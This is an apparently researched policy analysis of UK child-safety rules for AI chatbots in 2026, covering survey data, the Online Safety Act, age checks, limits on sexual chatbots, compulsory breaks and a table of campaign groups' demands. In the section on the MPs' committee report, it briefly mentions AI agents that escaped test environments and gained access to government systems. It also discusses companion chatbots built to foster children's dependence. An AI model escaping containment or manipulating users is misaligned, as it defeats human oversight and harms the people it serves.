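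Ofcom's November research, the most recent, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among children who used chatbots, 53% gave schoolwork as a reason, far more than gave company, and they could choose more than one reason. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety educator, reports that 81% of all internet users aged 8 to 17 use chatbots, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies that figure to ages 11 to 17. If Telecompaper is right, the share for ages 8 to 17 is probably lower, because younger children use chatbots less.

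Internet Matters surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025. It asked whether they had ever used particular chatbots, while Ofcom asked only about a six-month period, yet Internet Matters still got a lower figure. Use has therefore probably grown. The 56% figure, from Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), was published only six months before the 81%, and growth is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase. The question behind the 56% was about using "AI" for various activities, and some children may not think of Snapchat's My AI, which appears among their friends in the app, as AI.

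Another widely repeated figure, from the mobile network VodafoneThree, is that almost a third of children see chatbots as friends. LBC reported in a headline, apparently about the same survey, that a third of children "who use AI" describe chatbots as being like one of their friends. If the figure applies only to children who use AI, the share of all children is smaller, perhaps a fifth to a quarter. Like Internet Matters' 35%, it measures how children describe chatbots, not whether they have replaced their friends with them or even went looking for a friend.

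Campaigners also rely on Internet Matters' figures for vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Half of those who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, and 16% said they had wanted a friend. The survey included 188 vulnerable children, of whom 71% had used a chatbot, so the 16% is about 21 children. With a group that small, the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. The vulnerable group also overlaps only partly with children who are lonely.

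Internet Matters occasionally reads too much into its own results. It found that 58% of children who use chatbots thought asking one was better than searching for something themselves, and said this suggested "a growing reliance" on chatbots. One survey cannot show that a view is becoming more common. The same report had better evidence of growth in its finding that the share of children using ChatGPT had risen from 23% to 43% in 18 months.

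The same surveys only partly support OpenAI's argument that the law should treat AI as a tool for building and learning, unlike social media. Homework is the most common use in both, but 7% of children turn to chatbots for company, which is more than half a million of the roughly eight million people aged 8 to 17 in the UK. Internet Matters also found that 23% of users had asked for advice, on subjects from what to wear to mental health and sex, so a law written only for homework tools would miss much of what children do with ChatGPT.

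### Whether chatbots harm children

None of these surveys measures harm. A child who says she talks to a chatbot because she has no one else might be becoming more isolated, or the chatbot might be helping her through a bad term, and her answer would be the same either way. Vulnerable children's heavier use of chatbots doesn't establish harm either. Chatbots could be making some children's difficulties worse, but children with difficulties may also be more likely to seek out chatbots.

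*Talking to machines* (2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that one in five children who had used an AI assistant or companion had experienced "potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions" with it, and 32% had shared personal or potentially sensitive information. This is useful evidence that children, and not only researchers with fake accounts, have bad experiences with chatbots. But "potentially" covers a wide range, and a child who sees something inappropriate may be unaffected by it. The survey also offers little evidence about what regulation in Britain would change.

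Possible harm from companion chatbots is hard to test for because it may build up slowly. Ofcom's 2026 discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy*, covers risks beyond individual harmful messages, according to Children of the Digital Age. For example, a girl who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends may stop talking to them about the quarrels, but a test that scores one reply at a time would pass the chatbot if no reply broke a rule.

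Internet Matters ran a test that was closer to real use. Its researchers talked to ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI every day for 17 days, posing as a 12-year-old boy who had lied about his age and a 15-year-old girl. This method can show how a chatbot's answers change as it learns about a user, but not how those answers affect children, since no children took part. Internet Matters acknowledges that evidence on the long-term effects, good or bad, is limited.

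The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are the strongest reason to think that a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, and courts may establish more about what happened. But these cases cannot show how common such harm is. To find out, researchers would need to follow a large group of children for some years, starting before they use chatbots much, and compare those who become attached to one with similar children who do not. Most children already use chatbots, so it is getting late to start such a study. Ministers can reasonably act before it is done, as governments do with other products for children, but they should not claim that surveys of chatbot use already show how common the harm is.

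### Whether the children's duties reduced exposure to harm

Whether the Online Safety Act has worked on social media matters if Parliament is going to extend it to chatbots. In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the Act requires at least every three years. The report found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the Act's child-protection duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

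The Press Association story by William (2026), *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, made this sound worse by referring to children "suffering harm", which is different from seeing harmful content. The headline exaggerates further, because the law could have helped without reducing total exposure if exposure would otherwise have risen.

Ofcom's May report gives more detail about an earlier part of the same period. It compares surveys from before the duties began and about four months after:

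| Children aged 11 to 17, over four weeks | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled any harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
| Recalled the most harmful types, such as pornography or suicide content | 30% | 31% |
| Recalled bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them, or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom regards the rise in bullying content as significant but the overall three-point rise as no real change. The most encouraging result in the table is the fall in upsetting content, which Ofcom suggests may mean that children are seeing less of the worst material. That is possible, but the share who recalled the most harmful types did not fall. Children may instead have seen milder examples of them or grown used to what they see.

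The overall figures also don't show differences between companies. Children named TikTok more often as a place where they recalled seeing the most harmful types of content (42%, up from 35%), while YouTube and Facebook each fell by seven points. All three have the same duties, so part of the problem may be how individual companies carry them out.

More data from the same survey would not remove the limits of these comparisons, which depend on what children remember and are willing to report. Publicity about online safety could make children better at recognising harmful content, which would raise the figures even if they saw less of it. There is also no comparison group of British children to whom the duties did not apply. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026), written for Internet Matters, reports "some evidence of positive change" after a year. This and Ofcom's finding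 can both be true if the improvements are small or affect only some children.

There is even less evidence about chatbots. Ofcom's May comparison covers only user-to-user services, which excludes private chatbots, so it can't show whether duties on chatbot companies would work. The results do give the charities reason to expect that a legal duty may take a long time to change what children see. But they are far from enough to support Ambrose's claim that age checks and bans failed on social media, because the British duties involve much more than age checks and Ofcom measured only their first few months.

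techUK cited Australian figures on under-16s who still had access to social media after the ban. The figures show that companies had not fully enforced the age limit, but they do not measure whether the children who lost their accounts were better or worse off, which is what the charities and the Conservatives disagree about. Companies could also fail to fully enforce a British age limit on chatbots, though a ban that some children evade may still reduce how much the rest use a product.

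### What the evidence on age checks supports

Open Rights Group predicted that age limits on chatbots would push millions more people into age checks, and experience with the existing duties makes that credible. MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) summarises an Ofcom study which found that companies completed over 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The total counts checks rather than people, and some users must have gone through several, since it equals about one for every person in the country, including babies. It also doesn't show how many of the checks involved a face scan, which is the group's main concern.

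The Electronic Frontier Foundation overstates the evidence when it says people would have to "verify their identity" to use the web. In January 2026, among children with social media profiles who recalled being asked to prove their age, 28% had encountered facial age estimation, which does not require a name, and 14% had encountered a check that combined an identity document with a selfie, according to Ofcom's May report. Adults' experience may differ because they are more likely than children to have a document to hand.

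The civil-liberties groups have better support on accuracy, from the regulator, Ofcom. It warned that systems that infer age from a user's behaviour may be missing significant numbers of children, and said companies should replace or supplement them unless they can prove that the systems are highly effective. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT is such a system. Ofcom was writing about other services, and ChatGPT may do better, but OpenAI would have to demonstrate that.

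The warning is also awkward for privacy campaigners, because if Ofcom does not accept age inference, chatbot companies may have to ask more adults for a face scan or a passport.

Children's ability to get round the checks is less clear. In Ofcom's survey 16% said they could evade an age check, but only 5% said they had, and some will not have admitted it. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, but their reasons included watching foreign television and keeping personal information private, so the figure does not measure evasion alone. It may be more telling that 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or over. YouTube accounts for much of this, and some of those children have accounts that their parents supervise. But 45% of the age group use TikTok, and a quarter of parents say they would let their child on social media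 before the minimum age. A minimum age for chatbots that exists only in the terms and conditions would probably keep out very few children.

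## How the groups received the government's decisions from June to December 2026

Ministers announced their first decisions on 15 June, less than three weeks after the consultation closed. They said they would ban social media for under-16s and restrict sexual content on chatbots. In July they added compulsory breaks for children who use chatbots and ruled out an age limit for VPNs. By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, and Lisa Nandy, who now handled online safety, promised a law to keep nude images off children's phones.

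The social media ban dominated the first announcement, including its title, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (DSIT, 2026). The ban also took up most of the response, and some politicians who commented on the government's decisions did not mention chatbots.

### The June limits on sexual chatbots

DSIT set out two rules for chatbots in its progress statement of 15 June. If a chatbot's main purpose is to offer users a sexual relationship, its provider must keep out everyone under 18. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are adults to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

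The rule on general-purpose chatbots lets companies avoid many age checks, because a provider whose chatbot reliably refuses sexual requests has no sexual content to restrict. OpenAI, which said in 2025 that it would let verified adults create erotica, might have to check only the adults who want it. The rule should therefore affect far fewer adults than the general age limits that Open Rights Group had warned about.

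The scope of the restrictions will depend on the final wording, because the statement describes the restricted features in more than one way. The foreword by the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, refers to features "specifically designed" to enable sexually explicit interaction, while the chapter on chatbots refers only to features that enable it. DSIT also cited research that found grooming-like behaviour on general-purpose chatbots not principally designed for explicit content. If the regulations follow the foreword, a company whose chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old could argue that the child had prompted it and that the company never designed the product to offer it.

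It is also unclear whether the government will restrict romantic role-play that isn't sexual. CMS reported that Kendall's announcement covered chatbots that mainly offer "sexual or romantic" role-play, but the rule in the progress statement concerns sexual relationships. A 13-year-old girl might therefore still be able to use a chatbot that plays her boyfriend and says it loves her, as long as it never mentions sex. In the government's representative survey, parents had ranked romantic relationships as the riskiest feature of chatbots.

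DSIT took no action in June on chatbots that imitate friendship or empathy. It acknowledged growing evidence that manipulative design might lead children to form an unhealthy attachment and said it was still examining which parts of chatbot services created the greatest risks.

The department acknowledged that more adults would have to prove their age. It defended this by saying that nearly three quarters of the adults who responded to the consultation agreed with more checks. That figure seems to include the open survey of parents. In the full questionnaire, non-parents were almost evenly divided.

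Ministers expect that many adults will not need a new age check, because companies can already tell that they are adults. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives examples for social media, including an account that is more than 16 years old, a linked credit card and an email address that has already passed an age check. The account-age example will not help ChatGPT users, because OpenAI launched the service only in 2022.

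Kendall also asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy and data security when assessing ways to check whether someone is over 16. DSIT promised to support standards for age checks and to explore reusable checks, so that people would not have to show full identification every time. techUK had asked for a national system of this kind. Open Rights Group had asked for compulsory privacy standards, but DSIT offered only to help develop standards that show companies "what best practice looks like".

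### The statement by 47 partners of the Online Safety Act Network

Children's charities opposed a social media ban before ministers announced it. Three days before the announcement, *UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they thought a blanket ban could backfire.

The Online Safety Act Network, which had coordinated the campaign for Baroness Kidron's amendments, then published a joint statement with 47 partners. The copy on the website of Check My Ads, a signatory, is undated, but the statement discusses the ban of 15 June and was online by 1 July. It is therefore a response to the June decisions but not to the breaks that ministers announced on 15 July.

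The partners were 41 organisations and six individuals, including the NSPCC, 5Rights Foundation, the Molly Rose Foundation, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Samaritans, SWGfL, Internet Matters and Professor Lorna Woods. Most of the charities that had welcomed the February plan were among the signatories, but they were now much more critical. They said the government was moving in the right direction but called its response "fragmented and slow".

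The signatories' main complaint about chatbots was that ministers were bringing them only "partially" into the Online Safety Act. The government planned to regulate what chatbots produce, but the signatories wanted it to regulate chatbots as potentially harmful products. For example, if a companion chatbot begged a child not to log off, a regulator that looked only for illegal content would find nothing wrong with the message. If the law treated the chatbot as a product, the regulator could ask why the company built it to behave that way and whether anyone had tested it on long conversations.

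This criticism was accurate about the illegal content duties, but the signatories did not mention the June limits on sexual chatbots, which cover legal behaviour and what a product can do. However, those limits protect only children and do not require a company to assess its whole product.

The signatories made the same complaint about the social media ban. They wanted ministers to make platforms safer for everyone, and said much more needed to be done "ban or no ban". That wording let charities that opposed the ban sign alongside organisations with no position on it.

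They asked Burnham's government to adopt the Network's code on safety by design and its ten-point plan to strengthen the Act. They also wanted an annual bill on digital media, data and communications, and a standing committee of MPs and peers to scrutinise it. Like the Molly Rose Foundation in February, they reminded Labour that Lucy Powell had promised a new law while the party was in opposition.

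An annual bill would partly address the civil-liberties objection to ministerial powers, because MPs could amend it. It would also let Parliament respond to new products without giving ministers such broad powers in advance. However, the government would have to find parliamentary time for it every year, and opponents of online regulation could use the bill to weaken the law.

DSIT had already acknowledged some of these demands in its progress statement, noting groups' calls for more safety by design, risk-based duties on chatbots and more independent leadership on online safety. It said it would return to some concerns raised in the consultation that needed further attention, but gave no date.

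### Compulsory breaks for under-18s

On 15 July DSIT published its full response to the consultation. Chatbots will have to give all users under 18 regular breaks, which ministers hope will reduce excessive use and emotional attachment. The department had not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and said it would work on this with experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner.

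A break would interrupt a long session but would not change how the chatbot behaves before or after it. A companion chatbot could still tell a lonely 13-year-old that it had missed her when she came back ten minutes later. The measure therefore covers only a small part of what 5Rights and the Online Safety Act Network wanted.

Ministers decided that social media platforms must by default shut out 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am, though teenagers can change the setting. They announced no equivalent for chatbots. A 15-year-old will lose access to social media altogether but may still be able to talk to a chatbot at 3am, with breaks. The child access power would let ministers close chatbots to children at night, so leaving them open was a policy choice.

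DSIT also had better evidence for curfews than for breaks. It had tested overnight curfews, time limits and the removal of social media apps with about 300 teenagers over four weeks, and participants reported better sleep and concentration. The trials were short and relied on what families told researchers, but the department cited no similar trial of breaks from chatbots.

To give children breaks, a company must either know which users are children or give everyone breaks. This seems hard to reconcile with DSIT's promise in June that general-purpose chatbots would not have an age limit. A provider could use software to estimate age, as OpenAI does. An error would do little damage, because an adult mistaken for a teenager would only have to take a break.

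OpenAI had similarly proposed in May that chatbots suggest breaks to young people during long sessions. Ministers intend to make breaks mandatory, but children may notice little difference if the law lets them dismiss an on-screen reminder.

### Which chatbots the new rules will cover

DSIT said it would exempt chatbots that businesses typically use for their own operations or for customer service. This partly meets techUK's request to exclude AI features inside other products. A child is unlikely to become attached to an online shop's chatbot by asking it about a late parcel.

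The exemption is much narrower than it would be under the companions-only rule in techUK's policy paper, because the breaks will also apply to general-purpose chatbots. DSIT praised educational chatbots but did not say whether the breaks will apply to an AI tutor inside a school's software, and it left the detailed definitions to the regulations. A pupil halfway through a long revision session might reasonably find a compulsory break annoying.

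The department also promised stronger action on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, including bans on particular services if other measures fail. It will work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can already act against some chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental health condition. It is harder for the MHRA to act against a general-purpose chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice but makes no such claim.

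In the same response, DSIT said the Online Safety Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most. That is plausible, because the Act covers chatbots that search the web. However, it does not cover the pictures those chatbots generate themselves, and it still won't if ministers only extend it to companies it does not yet cover.

DSIT repeated the promise to make every chatbot provider deal with illegal content and said it would "act swiftly", but it did not set a date.

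### Why ministers decided against an age limit for VPNs

Ministers also chose not to ban VPNs or restrict them by age, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). This decision was the clearest win for Open Rights Group and the 18 organisations that had joined its May statement, several of which sell VPNs.

Organisations that disagreed about much else all had concerns about restricting VPNs. DSIT quoted consultation answers from techUK, the NSPCC and Kape Technologies, which owns ExpressVPN. Kape warned about costs, privacy and security, and techUK about civil liberties. The NSPCC said VPNs protected children's personal information, and that a ban would remove this protection "without making children meaningfully safer". All three answered before the decision, so their answers don't show how they reacted to it.

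The department gave similar reasons. It had heard that age checks on VPNs might harm users' privacy and drive children to riskier services. It also cited research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children said they had got round an age check. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth (13% of those aged 9 to 16) and borrowing someone else's account (9%), and an age limit on VPNs would not prevent either.

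The decision is not final. DSIT asked Ofcom to study how companies could detect people who evade the rules, and said it would act on VPNs if the evidence showed that existing measures were failing. A company that offers sexual features only to adults may also have to look for signs that users have disguised their location, which could make its chatbot less private for adults who use a VPN for ordinary reasons.

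DSIT also named the NSPCC as a partner in Keep SMART on AI, a project to send schools material on using AI safely. The charity was therefore working on a programme that ministers supported while signing a statement that criticised their approach. This is a reason not to describe it simply as a supporter or an opponent of the government.

### Lisa Nandy's statement of 8 September

Nandy told the Commons on 8 September that the government would legislate to make major technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). She said Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" since June. Both had developed changes to make it harder for children to share nude images. She called this a step in the right direction but said it did not match the scale of the problem.

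Her account shows that two large companies changed their products in response to a government demand, though she gave little detail about the changes. Ministers had given the industry three months to act and threatened a law if it did not. Nandy also said that the government would reconsider whether it needed the law if the companies developed adequate technology first.

She did not mention chatbots, but her proposals could still affect them. She promised to require apps used by children to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity, which might cover chatbot apps that generate nude pictures. Protection on the device might also block such pictures, whichever app they came from. Neither measure would stop a sexual conversation in text or help a woman whose colleague uses a chatbot on his own phone to make a nude picture from her photograph.

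The proposal closely resembles what two charities had requested. In February the NSPCC asked for technology to stop people creating, sharing or viewing illegal images, and the IWF later asked for nudity detection and blocking on children's devices. But Nandy traced the policy to an action plan on violence against women and girls that the government published in December 2025, before either request. The charities may still have influenced that plan, since they were already campaigning on the subject before it was published.

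In *Our response*, the IWF had welcomed ministers' focus on age limits for harmful features but also warned that no single measure was enough.

Ministers did not drop the earlier chatbot decisions after the change of government. When DCMS updated its fact sheet on 18 September, it kept the sections on chatbots, including one on how mandatory breaks would work.

### The evidence that peers heard in November

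On 3 November Kidron and Woods gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, alongside Damian Collins and Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP who as a minister helped design the Online Safety Act. The committee asked whether the Act could still work or needed fundamental reform, given that Ofcom had recently found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content.

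Wright thought the Act could still work and blamed much of the problem on Ofcom, which he said was not prepared to do as much as the Act allows. He suggested that the flat figures might mean that harms were multiplying as fast as companies dealt with them. This is possible, but the figures would also be flat if the duties had done nothing, so they do not favour his explanation.

Wright also defended the Act's general duty of care, arguing that any list of dos and don'ts Parliament gives companies goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. He was discussing the Act as a whole, but the point applies to the government's plans for chatbots, which so far consist largely of specific rules. A company could block sexual features and give children breaks, then find another way to make them dependent.

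Woods agreed with him about the general approach but said Ofcom's codes had concentrated on measures that the Act specifically mentions, such as systems for taking content down and effective age checks. She wondered whether the regulator had been "at sea" without more explicit instructions. If she is right, a general duty on chatbot companies may achieve little unless Parliament also tells Ofcom what it must cover. A law could set a broad duty and also list sexual role-play and emotional manipulation as risks that every company has to assess.

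Woods also warned against replacing the Act with a new one, because companies might stop trying to comply with the current rules while they waited. Her warning applies more to the Molly Rose Foundation's idea of a new Act than to the Network's ten-point plan, which would strengthen the existing one. She had signed the Network's statement, and her warning is consistent with a bill that fills gaps in the existing Act.

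Collins supported his view that platforms must look for illegal content by pointing out that Britain's Act, unlike Canada's new online-safety bill, does not expressly say they need not. Ministers could settle this for chatbots by stating in the regulations whether providers must look for such content in private conversations. Child-safety groups would probably want this requirement. Open Rights Group would have good reason to object, since people tell chatbots things they would never post on a social network.

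### MPs ask for safety evidence before release

Two weeks later, on 18 November, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including pre-release safety evidence, independent verification of companies' claims, and liability and redress when something goes wrong.

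Kidron had tried to add similar requirements to the Crime and Policing Bill in March, and Dame Caroline Dinenage had argued for them in the Commons. The committee, by contrast, was mainly concerned about the most advanced AI models, and cited AI agents that had escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems.

The report therefore adds cross-party support for the principle of testing before release, but it is not an endorsement of the charities' proposals for children. A rule for the most advanced models might cover the one behind ChatGPT but miss a small companion app that runs on an older, cheaper model, even though the app could be more dangerous for a lonely child. Testers could also examine a model thoroughly for its ability to attack computer systems without checking how it responds to a 12-year-old who says she has no friends.

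A select committee can only make recommendations, so the report did not change any company's obligations.

### The legal position in December 2026

The social media ban has advanced furthest. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, and the ban will take effect on 26 May 2027. Both Houses still have to approve the regulations.

The ban applies only to platforms where people can see content from other users, so it will not cover a purely private chatbot. It might cover a companion app that lets people browse characters made by other users, with likes and recommendations. Children under 16 will lose their X accounts and the Grok feature there, but the ban does not stop them from using the standalone Grok service. The limits on sexual features will have to address their use of that service.

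Ministers went from a decision on social media to a legal text in under six months, which shows that they can act quickly when they choose to. They had held the power to regulate illegal AI content since 29 April, when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law, but by 8 December there was no sign that they had published or laid draft regulations under it.

| Measure | Position on 8 December 2026 | Next date |
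|---|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for all AI chatbots | Power in force, but no sign of draft regulations | Progress report due by 31 December 2026, unless ministers lay a draft first |
| Limits on sexual chatbots and features | Announced on 15 June | Ministers promised further regulations by mid-June 2027 |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Announced on 15 July | Ministers promised further regulations by mid-July 2027 |
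| Social media ban for under-16s | Regulations laid, awaiting approval | In force on 26 May 2027 |
| Protection against nude images on children's devices | Legislation promised on 8 September | No date |

The progress report on illegal AI content that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires had also not appeared, but its deadline was still more than three weeks away. The progress statement of 15 June was separate, and ministers made it to comply with the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act.

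Even if the government lays a draft before the end of December, both Houses will have to debate and approve it, and Ofcom may need time to write guidance. The law firm Winston Taylor said in *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (May 2026) that the duties were unlikely to arrive before 2027.

The dates for the chatbot limits and breaks are less firm than the table may suggest. In June DSIT promised to lay further regulations within 12 months, and in July it gave itself a year from then, but neither deadline was specifically for chatbots. In December DCMS listed rules it would lay by May 2027 on livestreaming, contact with strangers, overnight curfews and access to social media without an account. The list did not include chatbots, though ministers may plan to deal with them separately.

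Parliament has made some progress on the worst images without using the AI power. Winston Taylor notes that the Crime and Policing Act made it an offence to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images. It also added a duty on social networks and search services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. That duty could help a woman whose altered photograph appears on X, but not one whose picture stays in someone's private conversation with a chatbot.

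Ellen Roome's campaign led to section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under this section, a coroner who learns of the death of a child aged 5 to 17 will normally have to tell Ofcom within five working days, so that Ofcom can order companies to keep information about the child's online activity. The section refers to "internet services", a term broad enough to include chatbots, though other rules may narrow the list of companies that receive an order. Only a technical part of the section was in force in the published text of the Act.

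### What the opposition said in December

The main opposition parties treated the regulations of 8 December almost entirely as a social media policy. Laura Trott said the Conservatives had had to "drag" the government into action (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). She called the ban a welcome step but said ministers also had to tackle addictive design. Her tone had changed considerably since February, when she accused them of choosing inaction, and her party had obtained the ban it wanted.

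Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesperson, said the ban was "riddled with loopholes". She expected children to scroll without accounts or move to smaller platforms that might be more harmful. The charities had made the same argument in January.

The comments that Self reported were about social media, and neither politician mentioned chatbots, so the comments do not show whether either party thought the June and July decisions on chatbots were adequate. The votes of Liberal Democrat peers in the spring remain better evidence that the party wanted stricter rules. Trott's point about addictive design would still apply to a companion chatbot that discourages a child from leaving, and a child who loses Instagram could move to a chatbot as easily as to a small social network.

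### Demands and results

The table compares what each group asked for with what it had obtained by 8 December. TechUK, OpenAI and Open Rights Group made their demands before the June decisions. "Promised" means ministers have announced a measure but have not yet made it law.

| Group | What it asked for | Granted or promised | Refused | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPCC, 5Rights and Molly Rose Foundation | Protection beyond illegal content, and age limits based on risk instead of a social media ban | Promised: limits on sexual features, and breaks | A ban-free approach to social media, and a minimum age of 13 for all chatbots | Features that imitate friendship, and a stronger Online Safety Act |
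| IWF | Illegal content duties for chatbots, product testing, a minimum age, and nudity blocking on devices | Promised: illegal content duties, and a law on devices | A minimum age for general-purpose chatbots | Compulsory testing before release |
| Ellen Roome | Preservation of a child's data after death | Granted in law, but mostly not in force | None | Whether it covers private chatbots |
| Baroness Kidron and her supporters | Criminal offences, testing and a right to go to court | Granted: a deadline for a progress report | The offences and the right to go to court | Testing, and duties on manipulative design |
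| Open Rights Group | Fewer age checks, compulsory privacy standards for them, and narrower ministerial powers | Granted: no age limit for VPNs. Promised: no age limit for general-purpose chatbots | Narrower powers, apart from changes made before the bills passed | Compulsory privacy standards |
| techUK | AI obligations for companion services only, and no blanket bans on features | Promised: an exemption for business and customer service chatbots | Rules for companion services only | AI tutors and other embedded features |
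| OpenAI | Safer settings for minors, and a legal distinction between AI tools and other digital services | Promised: limits on sexual features, and general-purpose chatbots open to children | None known | Parental controls and alerts to parents |
| Conservatives | A social media ban for under-16s | Regulations laid | None | Addictive design |
| Liberal Democrats | Film-style age ratings for online services | None | A system of ratings instead of one age limit for social media | Whether chatbots will get similar ratings |

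Charities, most parents who responded and OpenAI all wanted to keep children away from sexual role-play, and the government limited sexual chatbots. That match alone does not show that any of them influenced the decision. DSIT's explanation of the decision is stronger evidence of influence, because it quoted IWF's consultation answer and cited research by IWF and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. This shows that officials used the groups' work, although they may have chosen the policy first and looked for support afterwards.

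DSIT said its approach to VPNs reflected the evidence it had received, and it repeated several of the groups' arguments. But here too, nobody outside government can tell whether the NSPCC, the VPN companies or the likely difficulty of enforcing an age limit influenced the decision most.

The deadline for the AI progress report has a clearer origin, because ministers offered it to peers in April in place of the offences Kidron had proposed.
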